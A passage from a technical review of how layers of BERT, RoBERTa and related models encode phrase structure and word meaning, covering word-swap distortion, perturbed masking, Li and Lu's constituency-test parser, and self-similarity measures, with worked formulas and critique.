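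Swapping adjacent words caused more distortion when the words were further apart in the tree, and this link grew stronger in deeper layers. Alleman and colleagues also looked at attention heads, the parallel attention calculations within a layer. In deeper layers, more heads had a positive rank correlation between distortion and tree distance. A rank correlation ignores the overall size of the distortion, so this result doesn't just reflect every swap having a larger effect in deeper layers.

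### Alternative explanations

To test whether the transformer design alone could produce these patterns, Alleman and colleagues ran the experiments on untrained versions of all their models, with random parameters. In these versions, distortion was constant across layers and types of perturbation. The patterns must therefore come from training, although this control doesn't show which regularities of the training text produced them. Alleman and colleagues suggested repeating the tests on models pretrained on shuffled text, which still do well on many syntactic probes.

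The trends were largely similar in the other trained models: RoBERTa, DistilBERT (a six-layer model trained to imitate BERT), XLNet (which learns to predict words in varying orders) and ALBERT. ALBERT applies the same layer twelve times, so if its sensitivity to tree distance also grows with depth, the growth doesn't require deeper layers to have their own specialised parameters, and repeated mixing may be enough.

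The choice of distance measure also made little difference for block shuffling and phrase swaps. Results were similar with a cosine measure and with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of two sets of vectors that correlate best.

A harder problem is that words in the same phrase often occur together. BERT might handle "outlook gloomy" fairly well because the two words are a familiar pair, without any sensitivity to phrases. Alleman and colleagues measured familiarity by pointwise mutual information (PMI):

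PMI(w, v) = log [ p(w, v) / (p(w) · p(v)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were independent. If each word makes up one in 10,000 words of a text and the pair makes up one in a million pairs, the pair is 100 times as common as it would be by chance, and its PMI is the natural log of 100, or about 4.6.

They then estimated how much more distortion a swap causes when it crosses a phrase boundary, with and without a control for PMI:

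| Layer of BERT-base | Extra distortion, no control | Extra distortion, controlling for PMI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| 7 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| 8 | 0.034 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.041 | 0.030 |
| 11 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| 12 | 0.042 | 0.031 |

From layer 2 upwards, about two thirds to four fifths of the effect remains after controlling for PMI, and this remaining effect is statistically very clear. But PMI covers only pairs of words. Some of the remaining effect could come from longer familiar sequences, or from how unusual the new order is.

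In the table, the effect is largest at layer 12, but it grows most at layers 3 and 8 and changes little after layer 10. The top layers therefore mostly retain sensitivity that built up in lower layers. The effect is small compared with the random value of 1.41, partly because one swap moves only two words and the measure averages over the whole sentence.

### How much attention explains

Reordering can change a layer's output in two ways. The attention weights can change, so that "gloomy" draws on different words, or the weights can stay the same while the vectors they combine change. To measure the first, Alleman and colleagues compared each word's attention weights before and after a swap, using relative entropy:

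Δa = (1/T) · Σ a(i, j) · log [ a(i, j) / ã(i, j) ], summed over all words i and j

Here a(i, j) is the weight that word i gives to word j in the original sentence, and ã(i, j) is the weight after the swap. If a word's weights on two others change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5, that word contributes 0.8 · log 1.6 + 0.2 · log 0.4, or about 0.19.

When a swap crossed a phrase boundary, attention changed little in the early layers and progressively more in later ones. Controlling for this change substantially reduced the correlation between distortion and tree distance but didn't eliminate it. Alleman and colleagues concluded that attention explains part of the sensitivity and that distortion from the layer below also contributes.

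The two contributions are hard to separate this way, because distorted vectors from the layer below also change the attention weights. A more direct test would hold those weights at their original values, run the reordered sentence through the network, and measure how much distortion remains.

### Replacing words instead of moving them

Reordered sentences are unlike most of BERT's training text, and deeper layers might respond to that oddness rather than to wider context. In *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023) avoided this problem by keeping the original order and replacing one word at a time with another likely word. They measured how much each entry of a layer's vectors changed at different distances from the replacement. They tested RoBERTa and two models that process text only from left to right,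 GPT-2 and LLaMA.

The influence of a replaced word fell with distance, and it extended further in later layers. A mixture of two curves described the decline well:

θ(Δ) ≈ c · (Δ + 1)^(−a) + (1 − c) · e^(−bΔ)

Δ is the distance in words, and a and b set how fast each curve falls. The first curve is a power law, which has a much longer tail than the exponential, and c is its share. When a and b are both 1, the power law is 0.05 at 19 words, while the exponential is below one hundred-millionth. In GPT-2, the typical value of c rose from 0.108 in layer 1 to 0.274 in layer 11. RoBERTa showed similar trends, with influence spreading equally in both directions.

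Skrill and Norman-Haignere also joined five unrelated 12-word sentences without punctuation or capital letters. In later layers, a word's influence dropped at the sentence boundary by more than distance alone would predict. The effect appeared in all three models, and in GPT-2 it appeared for noun phrases too. An untrained GPT-2 showed neither the lengthening influence nor the drop at boundaries. These results are good independent support for Alleman and colleagues' findings because the perturbation is so different.

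*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) measures how much each position in a ten-word window contributes to a model's prediction through a given layer. The most recent words contributed the most, by a margin that grew with depth. This result is compatible with the previous one, despite seeming to contradict it, because a distant word can change a deep layer's vectors without contributing much to the next prediction.

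### What kind of information the swaps disturb

A large distortion doesn't reveal which information has changed. To find out, Alleman and colleagues trained classifiers on the vectors of intact sentences and then applied them, without retraining, to sentences with swapped neighbours. They called the loss "inference impairment":

impairment = log p(correct label | original vectors) − log p(correct label | perturbed vectors)

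If the probability of the correct label drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the impairment is about 0.41. There were three tasks, and their results differed:

- Part of speech: impairment was only weakly related to distortion.
- The label of the word's grandparent in the constituency tree: impairment rose with distortion, but only for swaps that broke a phrase boundary.
- The tree distance between every two words, using a version of Hewitt and Manning's structural probe: impairment rose consistently with distortion, and more steeply for swaps between words further apart in the tree.

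So the distortion is more closely related to information about larger structures than to word classes. Two features of the test weaken this conclusion. Each data point is an average for one layer, so distortion and impairment could rise together simply because both grow with depth. The test also treats the original tree as the correct answer, although a reordered sentence may no longer have that structure. A classifier may therefore fail to recover the original tree because the layer appropriately reflects the new word order.

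Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023), in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, did retrain their classifiers on perturbed sentences. This tests whether any information about the label remains, even in a changed form. Their 247 tasks covered grammatical case, gender, number and tense in 42 languages. Average accuracy for multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, was as follows:

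| Change to the sentence | Multilingual BERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| Mask the two words before the probed word | 88.4% | 90.3% |
| Mask the two words after it | 89.1% | 90.9% |
| Mask two words on each side | 86.0% | 87.9% |
| Shuffle all the other words | 84.6% | 86.1% |
| Mask the probed word itself | 75.8% | 80.0% |

Shuffling the context lowers accuracy by only about six points, because the form of the probed word often reveals its label. Even with that word masked, the classifiers do far better than always guessing the most common label (41.0%), so the context also carries a lot of grammatical information. But the classifiers use a weighted mix of all layers, so the table can't show at which layer the context matters. In a separate test on intact sentences, classifiers using a single lower layer were about ten points less accurate than those using the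 mix, while those using a single upper layer were about as accurate.

Word order matters much more when the model predicts a masked word. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026) masked one word per sentence and shuffled all the words. In English, multilingual BERT's accuracy fell from 21.9% to 1.6%, and XLM-RoBERTa's from 30.3% to 0.6%. Across five languages, the relative drop was 91% to 98%. The models' predictions therefore depend on something that shuffling disrupts, but this experiment doesn't locate it in any layer either.

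Reordering words usually changes syntax and meaning together, so a layer that responds to it could be encoding either or both. The classifiers of Alleman and colleagues don't distinguish between these possibilities, since all three tasks are syntactic. A small distortion can also change the meaning substantially. Swapping the noun phrases in "The lawyer betrayed the judge" should be a mild perturbation by their measure, because both phrases stay intact, but it reverses who betrayed whom.

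In BERT-base, the difference between breaking a phrase and leaving it whole grows until about layer 10. This gives a simpler explanation for Li and Lu's finding than the one they proposed. Later layers could work best for finding constituents because they are more sensitive to phrase boundaries, whether or not they also hold richer semantic information.

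## Masking, isolating and moving phrases

Li and Lu scored whole phrases to recover parse trees from a masked language model without training a classifier. The earlier *Perturbed Masking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) worked with single words and is easier to start with.

### Perturbed masking

Perturbed masking measures how much one word matters for predicting another. To find the impact of "watched" on "film" in "they watched a film this afternoon", a program first masks "film" and records the vector at the masked position. It then masks "watched" as well and records the vector at the same position again:

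1. they watched a ___ this afternoon
2. they ___ a ___ this afternoon

The impact is the distance between the two vectors. Since "film" is hidden both times, the model has to build the vector at its position from the context, and the difference shows what "watched" contributed. Repeating this for every ordered pair of words produces a table called the impact matrix, which has 30 entries for this six-word sentence.

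Wu and colleagues measured impact in BERT-base in two ways, by the distance between the vectors and by the change in the hidden word's probability. They turned each matrix into a dependency tree. On short newspaper sentences, the trees based on vector distance linked 58.6% of words to the correct head (the word they depend on), and those based on probability linked 52.7%. Linking every word to the next one gets 49.5%, and the same procedure on an untrained BERT gets 16.9%. The vectors therefore hold more grammatical structure than one word's probability shows.

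The matrix also reflects how words group into phrases. In "social media transitions on Capitol Hill", both "media" and "on" stand next to "transitions", but only "media" belongs to the same small phrase. Wu and colleagues found a far greater impact between "media" and "transitions" than between "on" and "transitions". Their parser, MART, splits a sentence where the average impact is high within the parts and low between them, then splits each part the same way until only single words remain.

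The usual score for such trees is F1, which compares the word spans in the predicted tree with those in a reference tree. Precision P is the share of predicted spans that are in the reference, recall R is the share of reference spans that the prediction contains, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

expressed here out of 100. Single words and the whole sentence don't count, because every tree contains them. MART scored 42.1 on the standard test sentences of the Penn Treebank. A right-branching tree, which always splits off the first word, scored 39.8 without using a model at all, because English phrases tend to branch that way.

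The gain is small, as reviewers of the paper noted. Wu and colleagues replied that their result is a lower bound, and that BERT may not group words as linguists do. For example, in their dependency trees the head of "on Sunday" is "on", whereas in the reference trees the head is "Sunday". On a second set of sentences, ignoring the direction of the links raised the lead over the baseline from 6.7 points to 12.2. The same caution applies to Li and Lu, who also score their trees against a linguist's annotation.

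### Three constituency tests

Linguists test whether a group of words is a constituent by changing the sentence and judging the result. In "they watched a film this afternoon", a pronoun can replace "a film" ("they watched it this afternoon"). The phrase can also stand alone as the answer to "What did they watch?" or move to the front ("a film, they watched this afternoon"). "Watched a" fails all of these constituency tests.

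For an earlier parser, Cao, Kitaev and Klein trained a classifier to judge whether the changed sentences were grammatical. Li and Lu instead measured how much the changes disturb a masked language model's vectors, expecting changes to constituents to disturb them less. They changed the sentences by substitution, isolation (which they call decontextualisation) and movement. In the table, ___ stands for a single mask.

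| Perturbation | Testing "a film" | Testing "watched a" | Vectors compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | they watched ___ this afternoon | they ___ film this afternoon | words outside the span |
| Isolation | ___ a film ___ | ___ watched a ___ | words inside the span |
| Movement to the front | a film, they watched, this afternoon | watched a, they, film this afternoon | all words |
| Movement to the end | they watched, this afternoon, a film | they, film this afternoon, watched a | all words |

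The substitution test replaces the span with a mask instead of "it", so the model predicts the replacement word. The isolation test keeps the span and replaces all the text on each side with a single mask, regardless of the text's length. The commas in the movement tests mark where the sentence was cut.

Each comparison uses the distortion formula from earlier, ‖H − H′‖² / T. Alleman and colleagues used the unsquared norm, but squaring it raised BERT-base's F1 from 47.6 to 49.0.

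Suppose isolating "a film" changes the vector for "a" from (1, 2) to (1, 1) and the vector for "film" from (3, 1) to (2, 1). The squared differences are 1 and 1, so the distortion is 2/2 = 1. Suppose isolating "watched a" changes "watched" from (2, 0) to (4, 1) and "a" from (1, 2) to (3, 1). The squared differences are 5 and 5, so the distortion is 10/2 = 5. Under this perturbation, "a film" looks much more like a constituent than "watched a".

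A span in the middle of a sentence has eight distortion measurements. One comes from substitution, one from isolation and six from movement, because each of the two moves is measured separately on the span, the words before it and the words after it. The span's score is the average of the eight measurements. Averaging keeps scores comparable for spans at the edge of a sentence, which have fewer parts to measure.

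### From distortions to a tree

Long spans tend to have low distortions whether or not they are constituents, so Li and Lu put each length on its own scale. They divide a span's distortion by the root of the summed squares for all spans of the same length in the sentence:

d̂(i, j) = d(i, j) / √( Σ d(i′, j′)² ), summed over all spans with j′ − i′ = j − i

The sentence "they watched a film" is short enough to work through by hand. Suppose a layer gives these average distortions:

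| Span | Distortion | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| they watched | 6 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| watched a | 6 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| a film | 3 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| they watched a | 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| watched a film | 3 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

The divisor is √(36 + 36 + 9) = 9 for the two-word spans and √(16 + 9) = 5 for the three-word spans. A tree's score is the sum of the normalised distortions of its spans, and the method picks the tree with the lowest score. The correct tree, (they (watched (a film))), contains "watched a film" and "a film", so it scores 0.60 + 0.33 = 0.93. The tree ((they watched) (a film)) scores 0.67 + 0.33 = 1.00. The other three trees score 1.27 or more.

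A four-word sentence has only five binary trees, but a 20-word sentence has about 1.8 billion. A standard algorithm, chart parsing, avoids listing them by building the best tree for each span from the best trees for its parts:

s(i, j) = d̂(i, j) + min over k of [ s(i, k) + s(k + 1, j) ]

Here s(i, j) is the lowest score for words i to j, and k is the last word of the left part. The algorithm starts with the shortest spans and works up to the whole sentence.

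### What the layer curve measures

Running the search separately on each layer gives a curve of F1 by layer. It would be natural to read the peak of this curve as the layer that responds most to the perturbations, but the size of the response drops out of the calculation. If every distortion at a layer is c times as large, then

c·d / √( Σ (c·d)² ) = d / √( Σ d² )

for any positive c, so every normalised distortion stays the same and so does the tree. Distortions could even grow by a different factor for each span length without any effect. This removes one problem with comparing layers, since a layer whose vectors simply contain larger numbers gains no advantage. Anisotropy also does less harm here than it does to cosine similarity, because a component that all vectors share before and after the change cancels in the subtraction.

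Adding a constant to every distortion does matter. The next table shows the scores of all five trees from the example with the original distortions, with every distortion multiplied by 10, and with 10 added to every distortion.

| Tree | Original | Times 10 | Plus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (they (watched (a film))) | **0.93** | **0.93** | 1.18 |
| ((they watched) (a film)) | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.11** |
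| (they ((watched a) film)) | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.29 |
| ((they (watched a)) film) | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| (((they watched) a) film) | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.35 |

With 10 added, "a film" still has the lowest distortion of the two-word spans, at 13 against 16. But the proportional difference has shrunk from a half to less than a fifth, and the method now selects the wrong tree. The layer curve therefore reflects how much less constituents are disturbed than distituents, relative to the overall disturbance, so a layer that responds strongly to every perturbation can still parse badly.

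The example also shows that the method favours trees with many short spans by default. If a layer had no contrast, every span of length k in a sentence of T words would get the same normalised score, 1/√(T − k + 1). This score rises with k, so the search would favour trees such as ((they watched) (a film)). This preference works against the right-branching structure of English, so it can't explain the method's score on English.

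However, the scale argument only holds if each layer enlarges the distortions from all three perturbations by the same factor, because Li and Lu average them before normalising. If movement distortions grew faster with depth than the others, movement would carry more weight in later layers, and the curve would partly reflect this change in weighting. When Li and Lu instead normalised each perturbation before adding them, the F1 of BERT-base barely changed (48.9 instead of 49.0), but that of RoBERTa-large fell from 48.8 to 46.3. Unlike Alleman and colleagues, Li and Lu also do not standardise the entries of the vectors, so a few entries with large values could dominate the distance.

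### The best layers

Li and Lu chose a layer for each model on one set of sentences and measured F1 on another. They also ran MART on the same models, and they quote results for a parser by Kim and colleagues (2020) that looks for large differences between adjacent words. The table gives results for the version of this parser with no built-in preference for right-branching trees.

| Model | Li and Lu: best layer | Relative depth | F1 | MART: best layer (F1) | Kim and colleagues: best layer (F1) |
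|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10 of 12 | 0.83 | 49.0 | 12 (42.1) | 9 (32.4) |
| BERT-large | 15 of 24 | 0.63 | 48.2 | 16 (42.9) | 17 (34.2) |
| RoBERTa-base | 11 of 12 | 0.92 | 46.7 | 12 (42.2) | 9 (33.8) |
| RoBERTa-large | 21 of 24 | 0.88 | 48.8 | 24 (41.3) | 14 (34.1) |

Li and Lu's trees are clearly better than those of MART and the right-branching baseline, but far from perfect. Shayegh, Cao and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Ensemble Distillation for Unsupervised Constituency Parsing* that even the best possible binary trees would score only 83.3, because reference trees sometimes split a phrase into three or more parts. One grammar model that learns from unannotated sentences scores 55.2.

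The best layer depends heavily on the method. All three parsers look for constituents, but their best layers in RoBERTa-large are 14, 21 and 24. MART works best with layer 24, the last one, possibly because it reads the vector at a masked position, which in that layer feeds the word prediction directly. Li and Lu mostly compare the vectors of visible words instead. No single one of these methods is enough to conclude that a particular layer encodes constituents.

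For other languages, Li and Lu used multilingual BERT. The best layer was 11 for Basque, French, German and Korean, and 10 for Hebrew, Hungarian, Polish and Swedish. Average F1 was 45.8, compared with 42.7 for the best earlier method that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Some of these languages test the method better than English does, because a right-branching tree is a much weaker guess for them. *Unsupervised Parsing by Searching for Frequent Word Sequences among Sentences* (Chen, Bollegala and colleagues, 2024) reports right-branching scores of 11.2 for Hungarian, 13.6 for Basque and 16.6 for Korean. Li and Lu's method scores 39.1, 44.0 and 43.7 respectively, on a different portion of the same data.

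Later researchers have rerun the method with the original code. Shayegh and colleagues published results for five layers of BERT-base:

| Layer | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 48.8 | 48.7 | 46.6 |

This confirms that F1 drops at the last layer, but layers 10 and 11 differ by only 0.1 points. The method involves no random choices, so repeated runs can't show how stable their order is, and a different sample of sentences could easily reverse it. The evidence supports a peak around layers 9 to 11. Layer 10 also did well on a second collection of English texts, with an F1 of 41.2 against 26.9 for right-branching trees.

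Chen and colleagues got 46.4 for English instead of 49.0, and 37.8 for Chinese, which Li and Lu hadn't tested. The 2.6-point gap in English is larger than any difference between layers 8 and 12 in the other replication. Both replications found the advantage over right-branching trees, but differences of a point or two between layers or models deserve little weight.

### The early peak in BERT-large

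Unlike the other models, whose F1 peaks in late layers, BERT-large peaks at a relative depth of 0.63 and drops in the layers above. Li and Lu suspected that BERT-large is more undertrained than BERT-base, which would leave more noise in its deeper layers. RoBERTa-large, which has the same number of layers but was trained much more, peaks near the top.

The comparison with RoBERTa is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it. Liu and colleagues found that BERT was undertrained. When they trained the 24-layer design on a similar amount of text but with about three times as many training sequences, accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows logically from another rose from 86.6% to 89.0%. Ten times as much text and five times as many training steps raised it to 90.2%. But they measured the performance of the whole network after further training on each task, not noise in layers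 16 to 24. They also changed the vocabulary, the size of the training batches and the way of choosing masks, among other things, and dropped the task of predicting whether one passage comes next after another. Any of these changes could have moved the peak. Li and Lu's explanation also requires BERT-large to have been more undertrained than BERT-base, which Liu and colleagues did not show.

Other results suggest that something about BERT-large is unusual. MART, too, works best at layer 16 in BERT-large and layer 24 in RoBERTa-large, so the early peak isn't specific to Li and Lu's perturbations. Kim and colleagues' parser works best at layer 17 in BERT-large and layer 14 in RoBERTa-large. This reversed order is hard to explain if BERT-large's upper layers are simply noisy. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, cites studies in which BERT-base beat BERT-large at subject-verb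 agreement and at detecting the subject of a sentence. It attributes such results to BERT not making good use of all its parameters, which is a different problem from too little training.

To test directly whether undertraining causes BERT-large's early peak, researchers could save copies of the model during training, continue well past the original stopping point with the same training setup, and compute the layer curve for each copy. If undertraining is the cause, the peak should move to later layers. Until someone runs this test, undertraining is a reasonable guess about one model, and the early peak remains a counterexample to the claim that later layers always work best.

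### How much each perturbation contributes

Li and Lu also left out one perturbation at a time, which shows what kind of information the score depends on:

| Model | All three | Without substitution | Without isolation | Without movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 49.0 | 47.2 | 44.2 | 40.9 |
| BERT-large | 48.2 | 45.3 | 42.0 | 45.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 46.7 | 43.9 | 44.4 | 41.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 48.8 | 46.9 | 46.8 | 40.2 |

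Every perturbation helps in every model, but movement matters most in all of them except BERT-large. This may be partly because movement supplies six of the eight distortions for most spans. However, movement also does well alone, with F1 scores from 39.1 to 45.9 across the four models. Isolation alone scores 32.5 to 39.7, and substitution alone scores 25.4 to 31.0. Neither beats the right-branching baseline of 39.8 in any model, so they help by correcting the errors of the other perturbations.

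German was an exception, where removing movement raised F1 from 43.9 to 45.7 on the development sentences. Li and Lu suggest that German depends more on word order than English does, but this seems unlikely because German marks case and lets phrases move more freely. A better explanation may be that a German main clause needs its verb in second position. Moving a phrase to the front therefore also requires reordering the subject and verb, which Li and Lu's procedure doesn't do because it only cuts and pastes the phrase.

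Chen and colleagues' own parser supports this alternative. They asked GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, to reword each sentence while preserving who did what to whom, and they scored each span by how often it reappeared word for word. Rewordings that moved phrases worked better than any other single type in all ten languages, including German. Unlike a fixed template, GPT-3.5 could presumably adjust the verb when it moved a phrase.

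### The conjecture about semantics

Li and Lu based their conjecture about richer semantic information in later layers on the idea that the method tracks changes in a phrase's contextual meaning, so it should work best in the layers that represent meaning best. This idea has some merit, because the test with a standalone answer assumes that "a film" means the same by itself as in the sentence, and replacing a phrase with a pronoun is supposed to preserve the meaning of the rest.

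Chen and colleagues provide some support for the link between constituents and meaning. Their parser reaches an F1 of 52.9 in English and 48.7 in Chinese just by counting which word sequences stay intact when the wording changes but the events stay the same. Phrases that name participants, such as noun phrases, stayed intact more often than clauses and verb phrases of the same length. Li and Lu found a similar difference. With BERT-base, their method found 65% of noun phrases and 74% of prepositional phrases, but only 39% of verb phrases, while right-branching trees found 72% of verb phrases. They say their method succeeded with noun and prepositional phrases because the meanings of these phrases depend little on context.

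But this evidence concerns constituents in general and doesn't explain why layer 10 scores higher than layer 5. The score is syntactic, because F1 only measures whether the spans match those in a treebank. A layer could parse very well without distinguishing "film" from "book" if it represented each word only by the parts of speech in its smallest phrase. Moving "a film" would leave the vectors of both words unchanged, while moving "watched a" would break up "a film" and change them.

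A more serious difficulty is that contextual meaning can increase a constituent's distortion, which the method needs to be small. In "the bank eroded last winter", the word "eroded" shows that "bank" means the side of a river. Isolating the constituent "the bank" removes that clue, so a layer that represents the river sense strongly should show a large distortion. All else being equal, isolation therefore favours layers in which a constituent's vectors depend little on the rest of the sentence. If richer semantics helps, the help must come mostly from the part of a phrase's meaning that stays the same across sentences.

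*Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers* (Yu and Ettinger, 2020) tested more directly how models represent the meaning of two-word phrases. It used 3,345 pairs of phrases that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. For example, "average person" and "ordinary citizen" were rated 0.724. For each layer, the study averaged the two word vectors of each phrase, calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, and correlated the results with the human ratings. Without a surrounding sentence, the correlation was highest at layer 1 in four of the five models, including BERT and RoBERTa. After that layer, it fell rapidly in RoBERTa but stayed fairly steady in BERT. With a surrounding sentence, the correlation fell less in the later layers.

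Most of this agreement came from the individual words. When Yu and Ettinger repeated the test on 410 pairs that contain the same words in opposite order, such as "law school" and "school law", the correlations dropped sharply, often to around zero. The main evidence for later layers came from XLM-RoBERTa, whose final layers gave the strongest correlations on these pairs when the phrases appeared in sentences. Later layers may still encode richer phrase meaning, but these results give little reason to expect it in BERT-base, where Li and Lu's method scores highest.

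Another possible explanation is that later layers draw on more distant context. A layer that mixes only neighbouring words could show that "a film" is a unit, but would be less able to do so for "watched a film this afternoon". Skrill and Norman-Haignere found that a word's influence extends further in later layers, and *Derivational Probing* found that the links inside small phrases appear in earlier layers than the main structure of the clause. If this explanation is right, the best layer should be lower for short constituents than for long ones. Li and Lu report distortions by span length and F1 by layer, but do not combine the two.

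The growing sensitivity to phrase boundaries that Alleman and colleagues found would explain the same curve even more simply. Movement, which contributes most in three of the four models, is close to the reordering they used. In BERT-large, layer 15 is the best layer for both Li and Lu and Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, so a separate semantic stage isn't needed to explain that peak. In BERT-base, the best layer is 10 for Li and Lu and 7 for the structural probe. That gap could reflect something beyond syntax, but it is weak evidence because the methods differ in so many ways.

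Reach and sensitivity to boundaries may well work together, since detecting the edge of a long phrase requires distant context. Together they seem more likely than richer semantics to explain most of the curve, because independent experiments have found that both grow with depth. Sentences with nonsense words could help separate syntax from meaning. *Derivational Probing* recommends them to control for semantic cues in syntactic probes, and they would suit Li and Lu's method just as well. In "they gloffed a brimp this afternoon", the grammar still marks "a brimp" as a phrase, but the main words have no familiar meaning. If layer 10 still produced the best trees for such sentences, its advantage could hardly depend on the meanings of the words.

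## Distances between a word's vectors

Li and Lu's scores show which layers separate phrases from other word spans, but they give little information about what a single word means in its sentence. A more direct way to study this is to compare vectors, either for one word in different sentences or for different words in the same position in one sentence. If context matters more in later layers, the vectors for the same word should move apart with depth, and those for different words should move closer together.

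Experiments on BERT have found both trends. However, a distance of 0.5 may not mean the same thing at layer 3 as at layer 11, so part of each trend could come from differences in scale between the layers.

### One word in many sentences

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, kept the word and changed the sentence. The sentences came from a benchmark in which words such as "dog" recur in different contexts, and the study left out words with fewer than five contexts. It compared vectors by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them and ignores their lengths:

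cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

A word's self-similarity at a layer is the average cosine similarity between its vectors in n different sentences:

S(w, ℓ) = Σ cos(h(j, ℓ), h(k, ℓ)) / (n² − n), summed over all sentences j ≠ k

For example, if a word occurs in three sentences and the three pairs of vectors have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its self-similarity is 0.8. If context had no effect on a layer's vectors, every word would have a self-similarity of 1 in that layer.

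A word's raw self-similarity is hard to interpret because of anisotropy, which can make even unrelated words' vectors similar. If random words have an average similarity of 0, a self-similarity of 0.95 means that context has barely changed the word's vector. But if random words have an average similarity of 0.99, the same score means that the word's own uses are less alike than unrelated words are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted a baseline for each layer, the average similarity of randomly chosen words from different contexts.

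In BERT-base, the baseline generally rose with depth, although it was much higher in layer 11 than in layer 12. The adjusted self-similarity fell with depth. Ethayarajh concluded that representations are more context-specific in higher layers, and found the same for GPT-2 and ELMo.

A context-specific vector doesn't necessarily capture contextual meaning. Words like "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest self-similarities, although they have few distinct senses. Ethayarajh attributes this to the variety of contexts a word appears in, more than to the number of its senses. For instance, the vector for "the" might reflect which noun follows it. Falling self-similarity shows that context increasingly influences a word's vectors, as it must if they encode contextual meaning, but that influence could also be grammatical or positional.

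Context also doesn't simply make the vectors of all the words in a sentence more alike. In BERT, these vectors became less similar in the upper layers, with some exceptions such as layer 12, but remained more similar than those of random words.

### What subtracting the baseline leaves behind

Subtraction corrects for anisotropy only in part. Suppose that every vector at a layer is the sum of a shared part, identical for all words, and an individual part at right angles to it, whose length is also the same for all words. The individual parts of random words have an average similarity of 0, and those of one word's different uses have an average similarity of ρ. The raw self-similarity is then

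S = A + (1 − A) · ρ

and subtracting the baseline gives

S − A = (1 − A) · ρ

We want to know ρ, the similarity between the individual parts of a word's vectors, but the adjusted self-similarity is ρ multiplied by 1 − A, which shrinks as anisotropy grows. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) reports a baseline A of 0.154 at layer 1 of BERT, 0.506 at layer 11 and 0.370 at layer 12. If ρ were 0.6 at all three layers, the adjusted self-similarity would be 0.51 at layer 1, 0.30 at layer 11 and 0.38 at layer 12. Context would seem to matter much more at layer 11 than at layer 1, even though ρ was the same at both.

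Dividing the adjusted value by 1 − A would recover ρ in this simple case. The original adjustment could have produced some of Ethayarajh's trend, but this calculation doesn't refute the trend because real vectors are more complicated.

### Different words in one sentence

*Analyzing Semantic Change through Lexical Replacements* (Periti, Cassotti and colleagues, 2024) studies how language models handle a word that gains a new meaning. It simulates this change by replacing a word in a sentence with one that doesn't normally occur in that context.

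The sentences came from SemCor, a collection of English texts in which annotators have marked the sense of each word. These annotations allowed replacements that fit the sense, such as "stone" for "rock" in "sitting on a rock" and "music" for "rock" in "listening to rock". Periti and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms (more general terms, such as "animal" for "bird") and random words of the same part of speech. For each of 4,651 examples, they calculated the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the original word's vector and the replacement's at every layer of BERT-base, multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa.

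To make layers comparable, they took another 3,864 sentences and replaced a random word in each with another random word, regardless of part of speech. The average distance for these replacements became the layer's unit of measurement:

normalised distance = distance for this replacement / average distance for random replacements at the same layer

For nouns, adjectives and adverbs, the normalised distance of synonyms and antonyms was about 0.6 to 0.8 in the first layer and fell to between 0.5 and 0.6. For verbs, this distance started at around 0.9 and fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 by the last layers. Random words of the same part of speech stayed at a fairly constant distance.

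Division handles a shared component better than subtraction does. In the simple case above, the cosine distance between two vectors is (1 − A) · (1 − ρ), where ρ is now the similarity between the individual parts of the original word and its replacement. The factor 1 − A appears in both the distance and the layer's average, so dividing one by the other cancels it. Therefore, growing anisotropy alone can't explain why synonyms move closer to the original word.

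The comparison between synonyms and random words is also a contrast, because the sentence stays the same. By this measure, whether the substitute is related to the original word matters more in later layers. But related words can differ in meaning. "Cold" fits most sentences about temperature as well as "hot" does, while a random adjective usually doesn't, so a layer could give "hot" and "cold" similar vectors just by representing which words are plausible there.

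Comparing synonyms with antonyms is more informative, since both are closely related to the original word but only synonyms preserve its meaning. For adverbs, the two remained about equally distant from the original word even in later layers. For nouns and adjectives, synonyms ended up closer than antonyms. This gives some support, though only for two parts of speech, to Li and Lu's conjecture that later layers encode richer semantics.

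Even synonyms were at least about half as far away as random replacements. This fits *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (2022), which found that BERT often gives synonyms surprisingly different vectors even when the phrases around them mean the same thing.

Noun hypernyms were consistently further from the original word than synonyms or antonyms. *Using Distributional Principles for the Semantic Study of Contextual Language Models* (2021) had already compared synonyms with hypernyms in SemCor sentences. In an example from ELMo, the synonym "catastrophe" had a similarity of 0.89 to the original word, while the hypernym "misfortune" had only 0.55. A hypernym is usually true of whatever the original word describes, so its distance again suggests that the measure reflects more than meaning.

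The results for verbs need extra caution. Periti and colleagues put both the original word and its replacement into dictionary form to avoid errors in endings. "The lawyer betrayed the judge" would become "The lawyer betray the judge", which is ungrammatical. They assumed this affects all types of replacement equally. That may be roughly true within one part of speech, but using dictionary forms makes verbs hard to compare with adverbs, which rarely change form.

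### Why the curve for random words is flat

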